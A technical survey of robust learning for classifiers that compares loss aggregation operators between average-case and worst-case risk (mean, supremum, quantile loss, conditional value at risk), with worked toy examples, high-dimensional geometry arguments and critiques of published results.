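# Loss aggregation between average-case and worst-case risk in robust learning

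## Many losses for one example: the average, the maximum and the range between

Robust learning trains models to keep working when something disturbs their inputs, such as sensor noise, a change in lighting, or pixel changes that an attacker has computed. Ordinary training lowers a model's average error over a set of examples. Image classifiers trained this way work well on clean images but have little protection against disturbed ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes changes that are too small for a person to notice but fool neural networks with high probability.

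Robust training considers each example together with perturbed copies of it. Each example then has many losses, but an optimisation algorithm minimises a single number. An aggregation operator is the function that combines the losses into that number. The average and the maximum are the familiar choices, and several others lie between them.

### Inner and outer aggregation

A classifier $h$ takes an input $x$, such as an image written as a list of numbers, and predicts its label. If the correct label is $y$, a loss $\ell(h(x),y)$ measures how bad the prediction is. The 0-1 loss equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for training neural networks, is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, so it has no upper limit.

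The perturbation set $\Delta$ contains the disturbances $\delta$ under consideration. For images it is often a small box, in which each pixel value may move up or down by at most $\epsilon$. The perturbation distribution $\mathfrak{r}$ assigns probabilities to the disturbances in $\Delta$, for instance uniformly over the box. With the example and the classifier fixed, the loss becomes a function of the disturbance alone, $L(\delta)=\ell(h(x+\delta),y)$. In the notation of Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, the objectives then share one form:

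$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathcal{A}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}\;\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over examples and stays the same throughout. The inner $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation operator. The two are easy to confuse because most functions that can serve as $\mathcal{A}$ can also replace the outer average, where they would emphasise hard examples rather than bad disturbances of each example. Even with the strictest choice of $\mathcal{A}$, the risk is still averaged over examples, so a classifier with a low worst-case risk may fail completely on a few images.

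### The mean and the supremum

If $\mathcal{A}$ is the mean, the objective is the average-case risk, $\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}[L(\delta)]$. Noise augmentation trains for this objective by adding a random disturbance to each example at each step and updating the model on the result. A single draw per example gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Under the 0-1 loss, the mean is the probability of a wrong answer. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines the probabilistic robustness of an input as the probability that the prediction stays the same under a random disturbance, which for a correctly classified input is one minus that mean.

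Adversarial training puts the supremum in the same place, $\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\delta)$, the least upper bound of the loss over all allowed disturbances. Mądry and colleagues trace this form back through robust optimisation to the statistician Abraham Wald. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. If the value of the outer problem is close to zero, allowed attacks succeed on at most a negligible share of examples. Noise augmentation offers no such guarantee.

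Nobody can compute the supremum exactly for a large network, because $L$ has many separate peaks. The standard substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point of the box, moves every coordinate a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any coordinate that has left the box back to the nearest edge, and repeats. The model then trains on the point where the search stopped. Since that point lies in $\Delta$, its loss is at most the supremum. To investigate how far below the supremum it might be, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concede that the search could still miss isolated peaks with much higher loss. In practice, adversarial training lowers the highest loss that a gradient search can reach.

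### Points of probability zero

The essential supremum is the smallest bound that the loss exceeds only with probability zero:

$$\operatorname{ess\,sup}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}} L(\delta)=\inf\{u:\ \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}[L(\delta)>u]=0\}.$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is the interval from $-1$ to $1$ with the uniform distribution, and the loss is 0 everywhere except at $\delta=0.5$, where it is 20. The supremum is 20. A random draw hits that point with probability zero, so the essential supremum and the mean are both 0. If the loss is instead 20 on an interval of width $w > 0$ around that point, the essential supremum is 20 however small $w$ is, while the mean is only $10w$.

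For a continuous loss and a distribution that covers all of $\Delta$, the two suprema agree, because any point with high loss has neighbours with nearly the same loss and together they have positive probability. The distinction matters for the 0-1 loss, which jumps, and for distributions that leave gaps. (Even where the two differ for a given classifier, they can have the same optimum when the family of classifiers is rich enough.)

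*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) gives a small example in which the risk depends on whether the gap between data points counts. Two data points lie on a line, at $-1$ with label 0 and at $1$ with label 1, and an attacker can shift either by up to $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ between 1 and 2. The two reachable intervals overlap, so every classifier fails on at least one of the points and the worst-case risk is at least ½. The essential supremum with respect to the data distribution ignores the gap, because all the probability sits on the two points themselves, so under it any threshold between $-1$ and $1$ has risk zero.

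Two of the families that fill the range between average and worst case, power means and exponentially weighted means, run from the average loss over the noise to the essential supremum. Robey and colleagues point out that the loss on the clean input is not an end of this range. The clean input is the single point $\delta=0$, and under a uniform distribution, changing the loss at that point alone changes neither the mean nor the essential supremum.

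### Two worked cases

Two toy cases make the operators easy to compare. The four-value profile is an example whose loss takes only four values:

| Loss | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 |

The mean is 0.245. The maximum is 20, and so is the essential supremum, since 0.001 is more than zero.

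In the other case, the spike, the loss is $H$ on a region of probability $p$ and zero elsewhere. The mean is $pH$. The essential supremum is $H$ when $p>0$ and 0 when $p=0$. The supremum is $H$ even when $p=0$, as long as the region is nonempty.

The usual criticism of the mean is that rare failures hardly change it. In the four-value profile, doubling the worst loss from 20 to 40 adds 0.020 to the mean, less than the 0.027 added by raising the ordinary loss from 0.1 to 0.13. An optimiser minimising the mean would therefore accept doubling the worst loss in exchange for lowering the ordinary loss from 0.13 to 0.1. Sampling makes the problem worse, because a hundred random draws have less than a 10% chance of landing in the region with loss 20. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, sum up the standard criticism of average-case robustness as "not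 robust enough", and note that random Gaussian samples are rarely good adversarial examples.

The maximum has the opposite problem. It stays at 20 whether the other 99.9% of disturbances have a loss of 0.1 or 19, and it would stay at 20 if the bad region shrank a millionfold. Rice and colleagues write that worst-case robustness may overestimate the risk from what are in effect "measure zero" regions. The maximum also stops making sense for Gaussian disturbances, because the worst one can lie arbitrarily far from the input. The essential supremum has nearly the same problem as the maximum. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, consists of 3,072 numbers. Inside its perturbation box, a smaller box with sides half as long fills $2^{-3072}$ of the volume, or about $10^{-925}$. If the loss spikes to $H$ only in that smaller box, random sampling will practically never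 find the spike, yet the essential supremum is still $H$.

How much this matters depends on where the disturbances come from. Robey and colleagues start from the premise that a few rare events cause most of the drawbacks of worst-case methods, and they cite evidence that adversarial examples occupy regions of small volume. Random disturbances are unlikely to land in such regions, but an attacker can find them in a few steps of gradient search. Zhao accordingly links worst-case robustness to security, and the probability of failure to safety and reliability where there is no attacker. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, similarly argues that many applications need only keep the risk below an acceptable level. That seems right for a camera in the rain, but not for a malware filter, because attackers choose its inputs to evade it.

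In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) try to find harmful disturbances while limiting the influence of the most extreme ones. Their method samples disturbances with a density proportional to $p(\delta)\,e^{cL(\delta)}$, where $p$ is a Gaussian around the input, $L(\delta)$ is the loss and $c$ is a positive constant, so high losses turn up more often than they would under $p$ alone. It then weights each sample in proportion to $e^{-cL(\delta)}$, so that higher losses count less. In their experiments, this consistently raised probabilistic robustness.

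But the two exponentials cancel. With enough samples, the weighted gradient is the gradient of the plain mean loss under $p$, so the method is another way to estimate the average-case objective. With the small batches used in real training, the match is only approximate. Their lower bound on robustness also simplifies to Markov's inequality: the probability of a wrong answer is at most the mean loss divided by the smallest loss that a wrong answer can have. For cross-entropy, that smallest loss is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$, because the right label has at most half the probability when a wrong label scores as high. For the four-value profile, the bound is $0.245/0.69\approx0.35$, while the true failure probability is at most 0.10. A low mean loss therefore loosely limits how often a model fails, but it is much less informative about how badly the model fails.

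### The choice of distribution

Every operator here except the supremum, which needs only the set $\Delta$, depends on a perturbation distribution that somebody has to choose. In *It begins with a boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) let the user choose a distribution for each input, typically the uniform distribution on a ball.

The choice of distribution can greatly change both the mean and the essential supremum. Suppose the loss on the interval from $-1$ to $1$ is zero except for a spike of height $H$ between 0.9 and 1. The spike has probability 0.05 under the uniform distribution, but 0.005 under a triangular density that peaks at zero and falls to zero at the ends, so the mean is one tenth as large for the same classifier. The essential supremum is $H$ in both cases, but it drops to 0 under a distribution that stops at 0.9. A claim that a model withstands 99% of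 disturbances therefore means little unless we know the distribution of disturbances. Where the real distribution is unknown, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a deliberately conservative estimate of the risk.

### Older forms of the idea

The same choice between average and worst case arose decades earlier in other fields, including the theory of algorithms. In *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng (2001) wanted to explain why the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear optimisation, is fast in practice although contrived inputs can make it extremely slow. They calculated the expected running time after small random changes to each input, then took the maximum over all inputs. Adversarial training applies the two operations in the opposite order, taking the maximum first and then the mean. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025)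 explains that smoothed analysis stays close to the worst case when the noise is small and moves towards the average case as larger noise obscures the structure of the input.

Chance constraints come from operations research. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, studied how to schedule heating-oil production under uncertain weather and demand, and a year later Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, gave the method its name. A plan must satisfy each requirement with at least a stated probability, rather than in every case. *A generalisation of the chance-constrained Charnes-Cooper approach* (2025) writes this as $\mathbb{P}(\mathbf{a}_i'\mathbf{x}\le b_i)\ge 1-\alpha_i$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the plan and $\alpha_i$ is the tolerated chance of breaking requirement $i$.

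Control engineers later found a way to reach such guarantees by sampling. In the scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, applied to control problems, the designer draws $N$ random situations and optimises against the worst of those alone. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, state how many are enough. For a convex problem with $d$ variables,

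$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+d\Big)$$

samples ensure, with probability at least $1-\beta$, that the design fails in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all situations. Their example, a noise compensator with three variables, needs 5,206 samples for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=10^{-10}$. The probability in question, they add, may describe how likely the situations are or merely how much the designer cares about each. The approach has since grown to cover conditional value at risk and more general decisions, according to Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*.

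The 2009 sample-size formula relies on convexity, so it does not carry over directly to training deep networks, which is a non-convex problem, but the way of writing the problem does. Campi and colleagues express the maximum as the smallest bound $u$ that the cost function never exceeds in any situation. Robey and colleagues write the supremum of the loss in the same way, then require the bound to hold only for a share $1-\rho$ of the disturbances, which turns it into a quantile.

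## The quantile loss: tolerating a fixed share of bad perturbations

Written out, the relaxed bound of Robey and colleagues is the smallest number that the loss $L(\delta)$ exceeds with probability at most $\rho$:

$$\rho\text{-}\operatorname{ess\,sup}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}L(\delta)=\inf\{u:\ \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}[L(\delta)>u]\le\rho\},\qquad 0\le\rho<1.$$

This is the quantile loss, or in their terminology the $\rho$-essential supremum. At $\rho=0$ it equals the essential supremum. Raising $\rho$ can only lower it, because more perturbations may then lie above the bound. Banks know the same quantity as value at risk, for instance the loss that a portfolio exceeds on at most 1% of days. If $F(u)$ is the probability that the loss is at most $u$, the quantile loss is $F^{-1}(1-\rho)$. (Robey and colleagues write $F^{-1}(\rho)$ in one place, which does not fit their own definition.)

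In the four-value profile, the loss exceeds 0.1 with probability 0.10, exceeds 1 with probability 0.01 and exceeds 5 with probability 0.001. The quantile loss therefore moves in steps:

| Tolerance $\rho$ | Quantile loss |
|---|---|
| below 0.001 | 20 |
| from 0.001 to just under 0.01 | 5 |
| from 0.01 to just under 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.10 and above | 0.1 |

At $\rho=0.01$ the quantile loss is 1, and it stays 1 if the loss of 20 becomes 2,000, although the mean would rise from 0.245 to 2.225. But a tiny change in probability can change the quantile loss a lot. If the probability of the region with loss 5 rises from 0.0090 to 0.0091, slightly more than 1% of perturbations have a loss above 1, and the quantile loss jumps from 1 to 5.

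The value at exactly 0.01 also depends on how the definition treats ties. Robey and colleagues introduce the idea with a strict inequality, $\mathbb{P}[L(\delta)\le u]>1-\rho$, which would give 5 here, but their formal definition allows equality. *It begins with a boundary*, by Bungert and colleagues, restates the definition with equality allowed, and this report does the same below. The two versions agree when the loss distribution has no jumps or gaps.

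Which perturbation sits at the threshold depends only on the order of the losses. If we square every loss, the quantile loss is squared too, so two classifiers keep their ranking on any given example. Squaring can change their ranking under the mean loss. The quantile's advantage is limited because the outer average over examples still depends on the scale of the loss.

### Passing and failing under the 0-1 loss

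With the 0-1 loss, the quantile loss equals 1 if the classifier gets more than a share $\rho$ of the perturbations wrong, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a classifier errs on 0.5% of the perturbations of one image, 2% of those of a second and 60% of those of a third. With $\rho=0.01$, the quantile loss is 0 for the first image and 1 for the other two, so its average is ⅔. The average-case risk is about 0.21, and the average essential supremum is 1, because the classifier errs on some perturbations of every image.

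ProbAcc($\rho$) is one minus this risk, which is the share of examples that the classifier gets right under at least a fraction $1-\rho$ of perturbations. Robey and colleagues consider this interpretability a main advantage of $\rho$ over the parameters of power means and tilted losses. The definition doesn't treat the clean input differently from perturbed ones, so an image can count towards ProbAcc($\rho$) even if the classifier gets the clean version wrong.

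The quantile loss has a less direct meaning when the underlying loss is cross-entropy. A wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so a quantile loss below that value still ensures that at most a share $\rho$ of perturbations cause errors. The converse is false because the classifier may be right on nearly all perturbations but too unsure to bring the quantile loss below 0.69.

Checking whether an image passes also takes many samples. If we draw 100 perturbations and accept an image with at most one error, an image whose true error probability is 2%, twice the tolerance, still passes about 40% of the time. To be 95% confident that the error probability is below 1%, we would need 299 draws in a row without an error. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, found that estimates of the share of correct answers took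 around 10,000 draws per image to converge for small networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They propose instead an analytical estimate that replaces the network with a linear approximation around the input.

### Why it is hard to minimise

Robey and colleagues describe the quantile loss as non-convex and non-smooth. They do not prove that it is non-convex, but a small example shows this. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and three equally likely perturbations give losses of $3\theta$, $3(1-\theta)$ and 0. With $\rho=\tfrac13$, one of the three losses may exceed the bound, so the quantile loss is the second-highest, $\min\{3\theta,\,3(1-\theta)\}$.

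Each loss is linear in $\theta$ and therefore convex, but their quantile is not. It rises from 0 at $\theta=0$ to 1.5 at $\theta=\tfrac12$ and falls back to 0 at $\theta=1$. Gradient descent ends at 0 or 1 depending on which side of the peak it starts, and the gradient is undefined at the peak. At either end, one perturbation has a loss of 3, but it falls within the tolerated share. Minimising the maximum instead gives $\theta=\tfrac12$, where no loss exceeds 1.5. The mean is 1 everywhere, so every $\theta$ minimises it.

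The gradient also contains little information. If we draw 100 perturbations and set $\rho=0.01$, the sample version of the quantile loss is the second-highest of the 100 losses, and its gradient comes from that one perturbation. The other 99 contribute nothing, even the one with the highest loss. With fewer than 100 draws, a single loss above the quantile would be more than 1% of the sample, so the sample quantile is the highest loss drawn. Under the 0-1 loss, the gradient is zero almost everywhere because a slight change to the model usually moves no example across the threshold.

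It is unclear whether a best classifier always exists. Bungert and colleagues consider two data points with different labels whose perturbation balls overlap. They set the tolerance to 0.9 times the probability that a perturbation lands in the overlap. A classifier that gives the whole overlap to one label fails the other point, but one that gives each label between 40% and 60% of it satisfies both. There are infinitely many ways to do this, including dividing the overlap into ever finer stripes. In the limit, every point in the overlap belongs half to each label, which is impossible for a classifier that gives each point a single label. Best classifiers do exist in this example, but a sequence of them need not converge to another classifier. The usual existence proof therefore fails, and Bungert and colleagues could not find another that works for the hard threshold. They do prove existence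 for suitable families of "soft" classifiers, whose outputs may take any value from 0 to 1.

In practice, Robey and colleagues replace the quantile loss with a convex upper bound, the conditional value at risk. Zhang and colleagues train on their lower bound because they consider the probability of a correct answer generally intractable to optimise directly.

### Does a tolerance of one half give the average?

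At $\rho=\tfrac12$ the quantile loss is the median loss, so it recovers the average-case objective only if the loss has equal mean and median. Robey and colleagues remark that a symmetric perturbation distribution, such as the uniform or Gaussian, is sufficient, but symmetry does not ensure that the two are equal. If $\delta$ is uniform between $-1$ and $1$ and the loss is $\delta^2$, the mean loss is ⅓ and the median is ¼. In the four-value profile the mean is 0.245 and the median is 0.1. For a spike with probability below one half, the median is 0 however high the spike is.

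The remark holds when the loss is linear in the perturbation, because the loss then inherits the symmetry of the noise. But for a linear classifier under the 0-1 loss, symmetric noise causes errors more than half the time exactly when the clean input is already misclassified. So $\rho=\tfrac12$ gives the error rate on clean inputs, not the average error rate under noise.

The version of the work in Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), omits the remark and notes only that the objective does not approach the average as $\rho$ approaches 1. It instead approaches the smallest loss, ignoring values that occur with probability zero. Both versions define the training problem at $\rho=1$ to be the average-case one. This matters little in practice, since the values of $\rho$ of interest are close to zero.

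### How little a random perturbation moves a linear classifier

A tolerance of 1% sounds strict. In high dimensions it is much weaker than it sounds, and a linear classifier shows by how much.

A linear classifier divides the input space with a flat boundary. Let $m$ be the distance from a correctly classified input to that boundary. A perturbation changes the prediction only if it moves the input more than $m$ toward the boundary, and movement parallel to the boundary has no effect. If perturbations come from a Euclidean ball of radius $\epsilon$, an attacker can move the input the full distance $\epsilon$ straight toward the boundary, so the classifier withstands every perturbation only if $m\ge\epsilon$.

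A random draw from the ball is also almost as long as it can be, but its length is spread over all $d$ directions. Robey and colleagues calculate the effect in two steps. They begin by showing that nearly all of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. For $d=3{,}072$, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the outermost 0.26% of the radius contains 99.97% of the volume. This lets them replace the ball by its surface. They then use the fact that one coordinate of a random point on a high-dimensional sphere is approximately normal, with standard deviation $\epsilon/\sqrt d$. The perturbations that cross the boundary form a spherical cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off the ball. The cap has probability $\rho$ when the cut lies at a distance from the centre of about

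$$v_\rho\approx\frac{\epsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. An input passes if $m\ge v_\rho$. For $\rho=0.01$ we have $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx2.33$ and $\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$, so the classifier need only withstand a shift of 4.2% of $\epsilon$. Withstanding every perturbation takes a margin about 24 times as large.

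A much smaller $\rho$ does not change the picture much, because $\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)$ grows only about as fast as the square root of $2\ln(1/\rho)$:

| Tolerance $\rho$ | Margin needed for $d=3{,}072$, as a share of $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.01 | 4.2% |
| 0.001 | 5.6% |
| one in a million | 8.6% |
| one in a billion | 11% |
| 0 | 100% |

The perturbations that reach more than halfway towards an attacker's best result are rarer than any sampling scheme could cope with. The normal approximation is unreliable so far out, but there is an exact formula for the cap:

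$$\mathbb{P}\big[w\cdot\delta>\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\big]=\tfrac12\,I_{3/4}\!\left(\tfrac{d+1}{2},\tfrac12\right)\approx1.5\times10^{-194}.$$

Here $w$ is a unit vector pointing towards the boundary, and $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function. (The normal approximation gives about $10^{-169}$.) A computer that had drawn a billion perturbations a second since the Big Bang would have drawn about $4\times10^{26}$, and would almost certainly not have hit this cap. Gradient search can reach it easily, because for a linear classifier the gradient of the loss points straight at the boundary.

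### Boxes and curved boundaries

Image experiments mostly use boxes instead of balls, and real networks are not linear. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) address both complications in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*. They ask how many times larger than the smallest successful attack random noise must be to change the classifier's answer with a given probability. For a box and a linear classifier with weights $w$, this ratio is of order $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, the sum of the absolute weights divided by their Euclidean length. For typical weights this is again of order $\sqrt d$.

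The exception is a classifier that uses only one input coordinate, which makes the problem one-dimensional. With uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ and a tolerance of 1%, such a classifier must withstand a shift of $0.98\,\epsilon$, almost the worst case. A classifier that gives all 3,072 coordinates weights of equal size needs only about 2.4% of the margin that the worst case would require. How strict a given $\rho$ is therefore depends on the classifier as well as the noise, with the same $\rho$ being closer to the worst case for models that rely on fewer inputs.

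Franceschi and colleagues extend the result to curved boundaries that are almost flat near the input, meaning that the nearby part of the boundary fits between two parallel planes. They report that their formulas accurately predict how robust modern image networks are to noise.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, ran a similar test with Gaussian noise. They start from a linear model that errs on 1% of noisy inputs when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate. Its boundary is about 0.23 from the clean input, regardless of dimension. In three dimensions, the noise typically has a length of about 0.17, so the nearest error is farther away than a typical noisy input. In 3,072 dimensions, the typical length is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error.

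They then tested real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line that the linear formula predicts. For one photograph of a panda, noise with a typical length of 31.4 made the network classify it as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The linear formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the formula. Its errors were farther away than its performance in noise would suggest, as one would expect from a method that trains directly against nearby errors.

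*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) also analyses a case between random noise and an unrestricted attacker. In this "semi-random" case, the disturbance is the worst one within a randomly chosen $m$-dimensional subspace. If the boundary is flat enough, the length needed to change the answer is roughly $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the distance to the boundary. For fully random noise the factor is $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. It falls to 10 if an attacker controls a random 1% of the directions.

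### The cost in accuracy for two Gaussian classes

Robey and colleagues use the cap calculation to study the conflict between robustness and accuracy. In their model, a share $\pi$ of examples are labeled $+1$ and the rest $-1$. Inputs labeled $+1$ are normally distributed around a point $\mu$, and those labeled $-1$ around $-\mu$, with standard deviation 1 in every direction. Perturbations are uniform in a ball of radius $\epsilon<\|\mu\|$.

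Without perturbations, the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate, answers $+1$ when $x\cdot\mu>q/2$, where $q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$. With perturbations and the 0-1 quantile loss, an example passes only if it lies on the correct side of the boundary by at least $v_\rho$. Counting failures is then the same as moving each class a distance $v_\rho$ towards the boundary and counting ordinary errors. The robust problem thus becomes an ordinary one with the class centres closer together, and the best linear classifier is

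$$h_\rho(x)=\operatorname{sign}\!\left(x\cdot\mu\Big(1-\frac{v_\rho}{\|\mu\|}\Big)-\frac q2\right).$$

(At this step, the published proof has $\rho$ where it should have the distance $v_\rho$.) The formula gives the Bayes classifier at $\rho=\tfrac12$, where $v_\rho=0$, and the best worst-case classifier at $\rho=0$, where $v_\rho=\epsilon$.

For equally common classes, the failure rate is $\Phi(v_\rho-\|\mu\|)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The lowest possible error rate on clean inputs is $\Phi(-\|\mu\|)$. The gap between them is roughly proportional to $v_\rho$, and so it shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ for any fixed positive $\rho$. At $\rho=0$ it does not shrink at all. With $\|\mu\|=2$ and $\epsilon=1$, the numbers are:

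| | Lowest failure rate |
|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 2.3% |
| $\rho=0.01$, $d=100$ | 3.8% |
| $\rho=0.01$, $d=3{,}072$ | 2.5% |
| $\rho=0.01$, $d=150{,}528$ (a 224×224 colour image) | 2.3% |
| $\rho=0$, any $d$ | 15.9% |

The proposition compares two classifiers under two different criteria, so this gap is not quite the "price of robustness" in the usual sense, which is the accuracy on clean inputs that a robust classifier gives up. When the classes are equally common, $q=0$, and the factor in front of $x\cdot\mu$ changes the score but not its sign. The same classifier is then optimal for every $\rho$, including zero, and robustness does not reduce clean accuracy. The 15.9% only shows that the worst-case criterion is harder to satisfy.

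The worst-case classifier does lose clean accuracy when one class is more common. If 90% of examples have the label $+1$, the Bayes classifier has a clean error rate of 1.2%. The worst-case classifier moves the boundary further into the rarer class's region, which raises the clean error rate to 1.9%. With $\rho=0.01$ and $d=3{,}072$, the increase is less than a thousandth of a percentage point. So the conclusion about the trade-off also holds on the stricter measure, at least in this model.

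Linear regression behaves similarly. Here the inputs are standard normal, and the target is $y=\theta_0\cdot x+z$, where $z$ is normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The loss is the squared error, and the lowest possible clean risk is $\sigma^2$. If a predictor $\theta$ has an error of $r=\theta\cdot x-y$ on the clean input, an attacker can raise its loss to $(|r|+\epsilon\|\theta\|)^2$. The quantile loss for $\rho>0$ is approximately

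$$r^2+\frac{2\,\epsilon\,\|\theta\|\,|r|}{\sqrt d}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho).$$

(The published lemma omits the absolute value around $r$, without which the extra term would average to zero at $\theta_0$.) The extra term again shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. For $\sigma=\|\theta_0\|=\epsilon=1$, $d=3{,}072$ and $\rho=0.01$, the true coefficients $\theta_0$ have a risk of about 1.07, close to the clean optimum of 1. In the worst case their risk is about 3.6, and the best linear predictor always predicts zero, with a risk of 2.

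### A vanishing trade-off or a weak requirement

Robey and colleagues conclude that in high dimensions, a model can be protected against any fixed share of perturbations below 100% with almost no loss of accuracy. Protecting it against all of them still reduces accuracy substantially, so they describe a "phase transition" at $\rho=0$.

The same formula can also be read as showing that robustness becomes easy to achieve because the requirement has become weak. In the Gaussian example, the Bayes classifier ignores perturbations, yet its error at $\rho=0.01$ is already within a quarter of a percentage point of its clean error rate, so there is very little robustness left to gain. The phase transition also occurs only in the limit of infinite dimension. For any finite $d$, the required margin rises continuously from $v_\rho$ to $\epsilon$ as $\rho$ falls to zero, but most of the rise happens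 at values of $\rho$ far too small to matter in practice.

The result also depends on what stays fixed as $d$ grows. Robey and colleagues hold $\epsilon$ and $\|\mu\|$ constant, so the noise in each coordinate shrinks. If the noise per coordinate stays constant instead, $\epsilon$ grows as $\sqrt d$ and $v_\rho$ stays constant, so the requirement does not weaken in absolute terms, although an attacker's advantage over random noise still grows as $\sqrt d$. Constant noise per coordinate seems the more natural assumption for a camera with more pixels, where each pixel has its own sensor noise.

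Image networks do not automatically meet this requirement. In experiments by Robey and colleagues, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classified 94% of clean images correctly but reached a ProbAcc(0.01) of only 79%. The noise was uniform in a box with $\epsilon=8/255$, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If the boundary is nearly flat and depends on many pixels, passing at $\rho=0.01$ requires a Euclidean distance to the boundary of only about 0.04, while the noise typically has a length of about 1. Failure then means that the boundary is extremely close, so it makes sense to train against such failures. But passing shows only that the boundary is a little farther away than that.

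Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that even a nonlinear network cannot keep its few errors far from typical noisy inputs when the noise is Gaussian. If a classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of those copies lie within $2.33\,\sigma$ of an error, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation per coordinate. By comparison, the noise itself has a length of about $55\,\sigma$ for a CIFAR-10 image. A flat boundary attains this limit exactly, so no nonlinear classifier with the same error rate can keep its errors farther from typical noisy inputs than a linear one does.

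*PRBench* reports that adversarial training usually makes models probabilistically robust as well, but that training for probabilistic robustness does not usually produce adversarial robustness. This is expected if the probabilistic requirement is the weaker of the two.

A weak requirement can be enough against sensor noise, or against the unsophisticated attackers that *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* mentions, who try random noise until something works. Against an attacker who can compute gradients, lowering $\rho$ is a poor substitute for searching for bad perturbations, because checking even a tolerance of one in a billion by sampling would take billions of draws per image.

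## Conditional value at risk: averaging the worst share

The quantile loss marks where the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations begins, but it does not depend on how bad those perturbations are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over that worst share. In the four-value profile, the worst 1% of perturbations consists of the 0.1% with a loss of 20 and the 0.9% with a loss of 5, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.01}=\frac{0.001\cdot20+0.009\cdot5}{0.01}=6.5.$$

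If the loss of 20 becomes 2,000, CVaR rises to 204.5, while the quantile loss stays at 1. With the original loss of 20, CVaR is 1.55 at $\rho=0.10$. At $\rho=1$ the worst share includes every perturbation, so CVaR is the mean, 0.245. As $\rho$ falls to zero, CVaR rises to the essential supremum, 20. Unlike the quantile loss, CVaR therefore covers the range from the average case to the essential supremum.

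The finance literature also calls this quantity expected shortfall and usually labels it by the share of outcomes left out. Robey and colleagues write $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95}$ for the average over the worst 5%, which is $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ in the notation here.

For a spike of height $H$ and probability $p$, CVaR is $\min(p/\rho,1)\cdot H$. It grows in proportion to $p$ until the spike fills the worst share at $p=\rho$, then stays at $H$. Setting $H=1$ gives the 0-1 loss. For the three images from the last section, with error rates of 0.5%, 2% and 60%, CVaR at $\rho=0.01$ is ½, 1 and 1, so only the first value differs from the quantile loss. Lowering an error rate that is already within the tolerance therefore reduces CVaR, but cutting 60% to 30% changes neither CVaR nor the quantile loss.

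### A formula that needs no sorting

The obvious way to compute CVaR is to find the quantile loss first and then average everything beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that a single minimisation does both:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(L)=\min_{\alpha\in\mathbb{R}}\Big\{\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak r}\big[(L(\delta)-\alpha)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

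Here $(z)_+$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, so the expectation is the average amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold $\alpha$.

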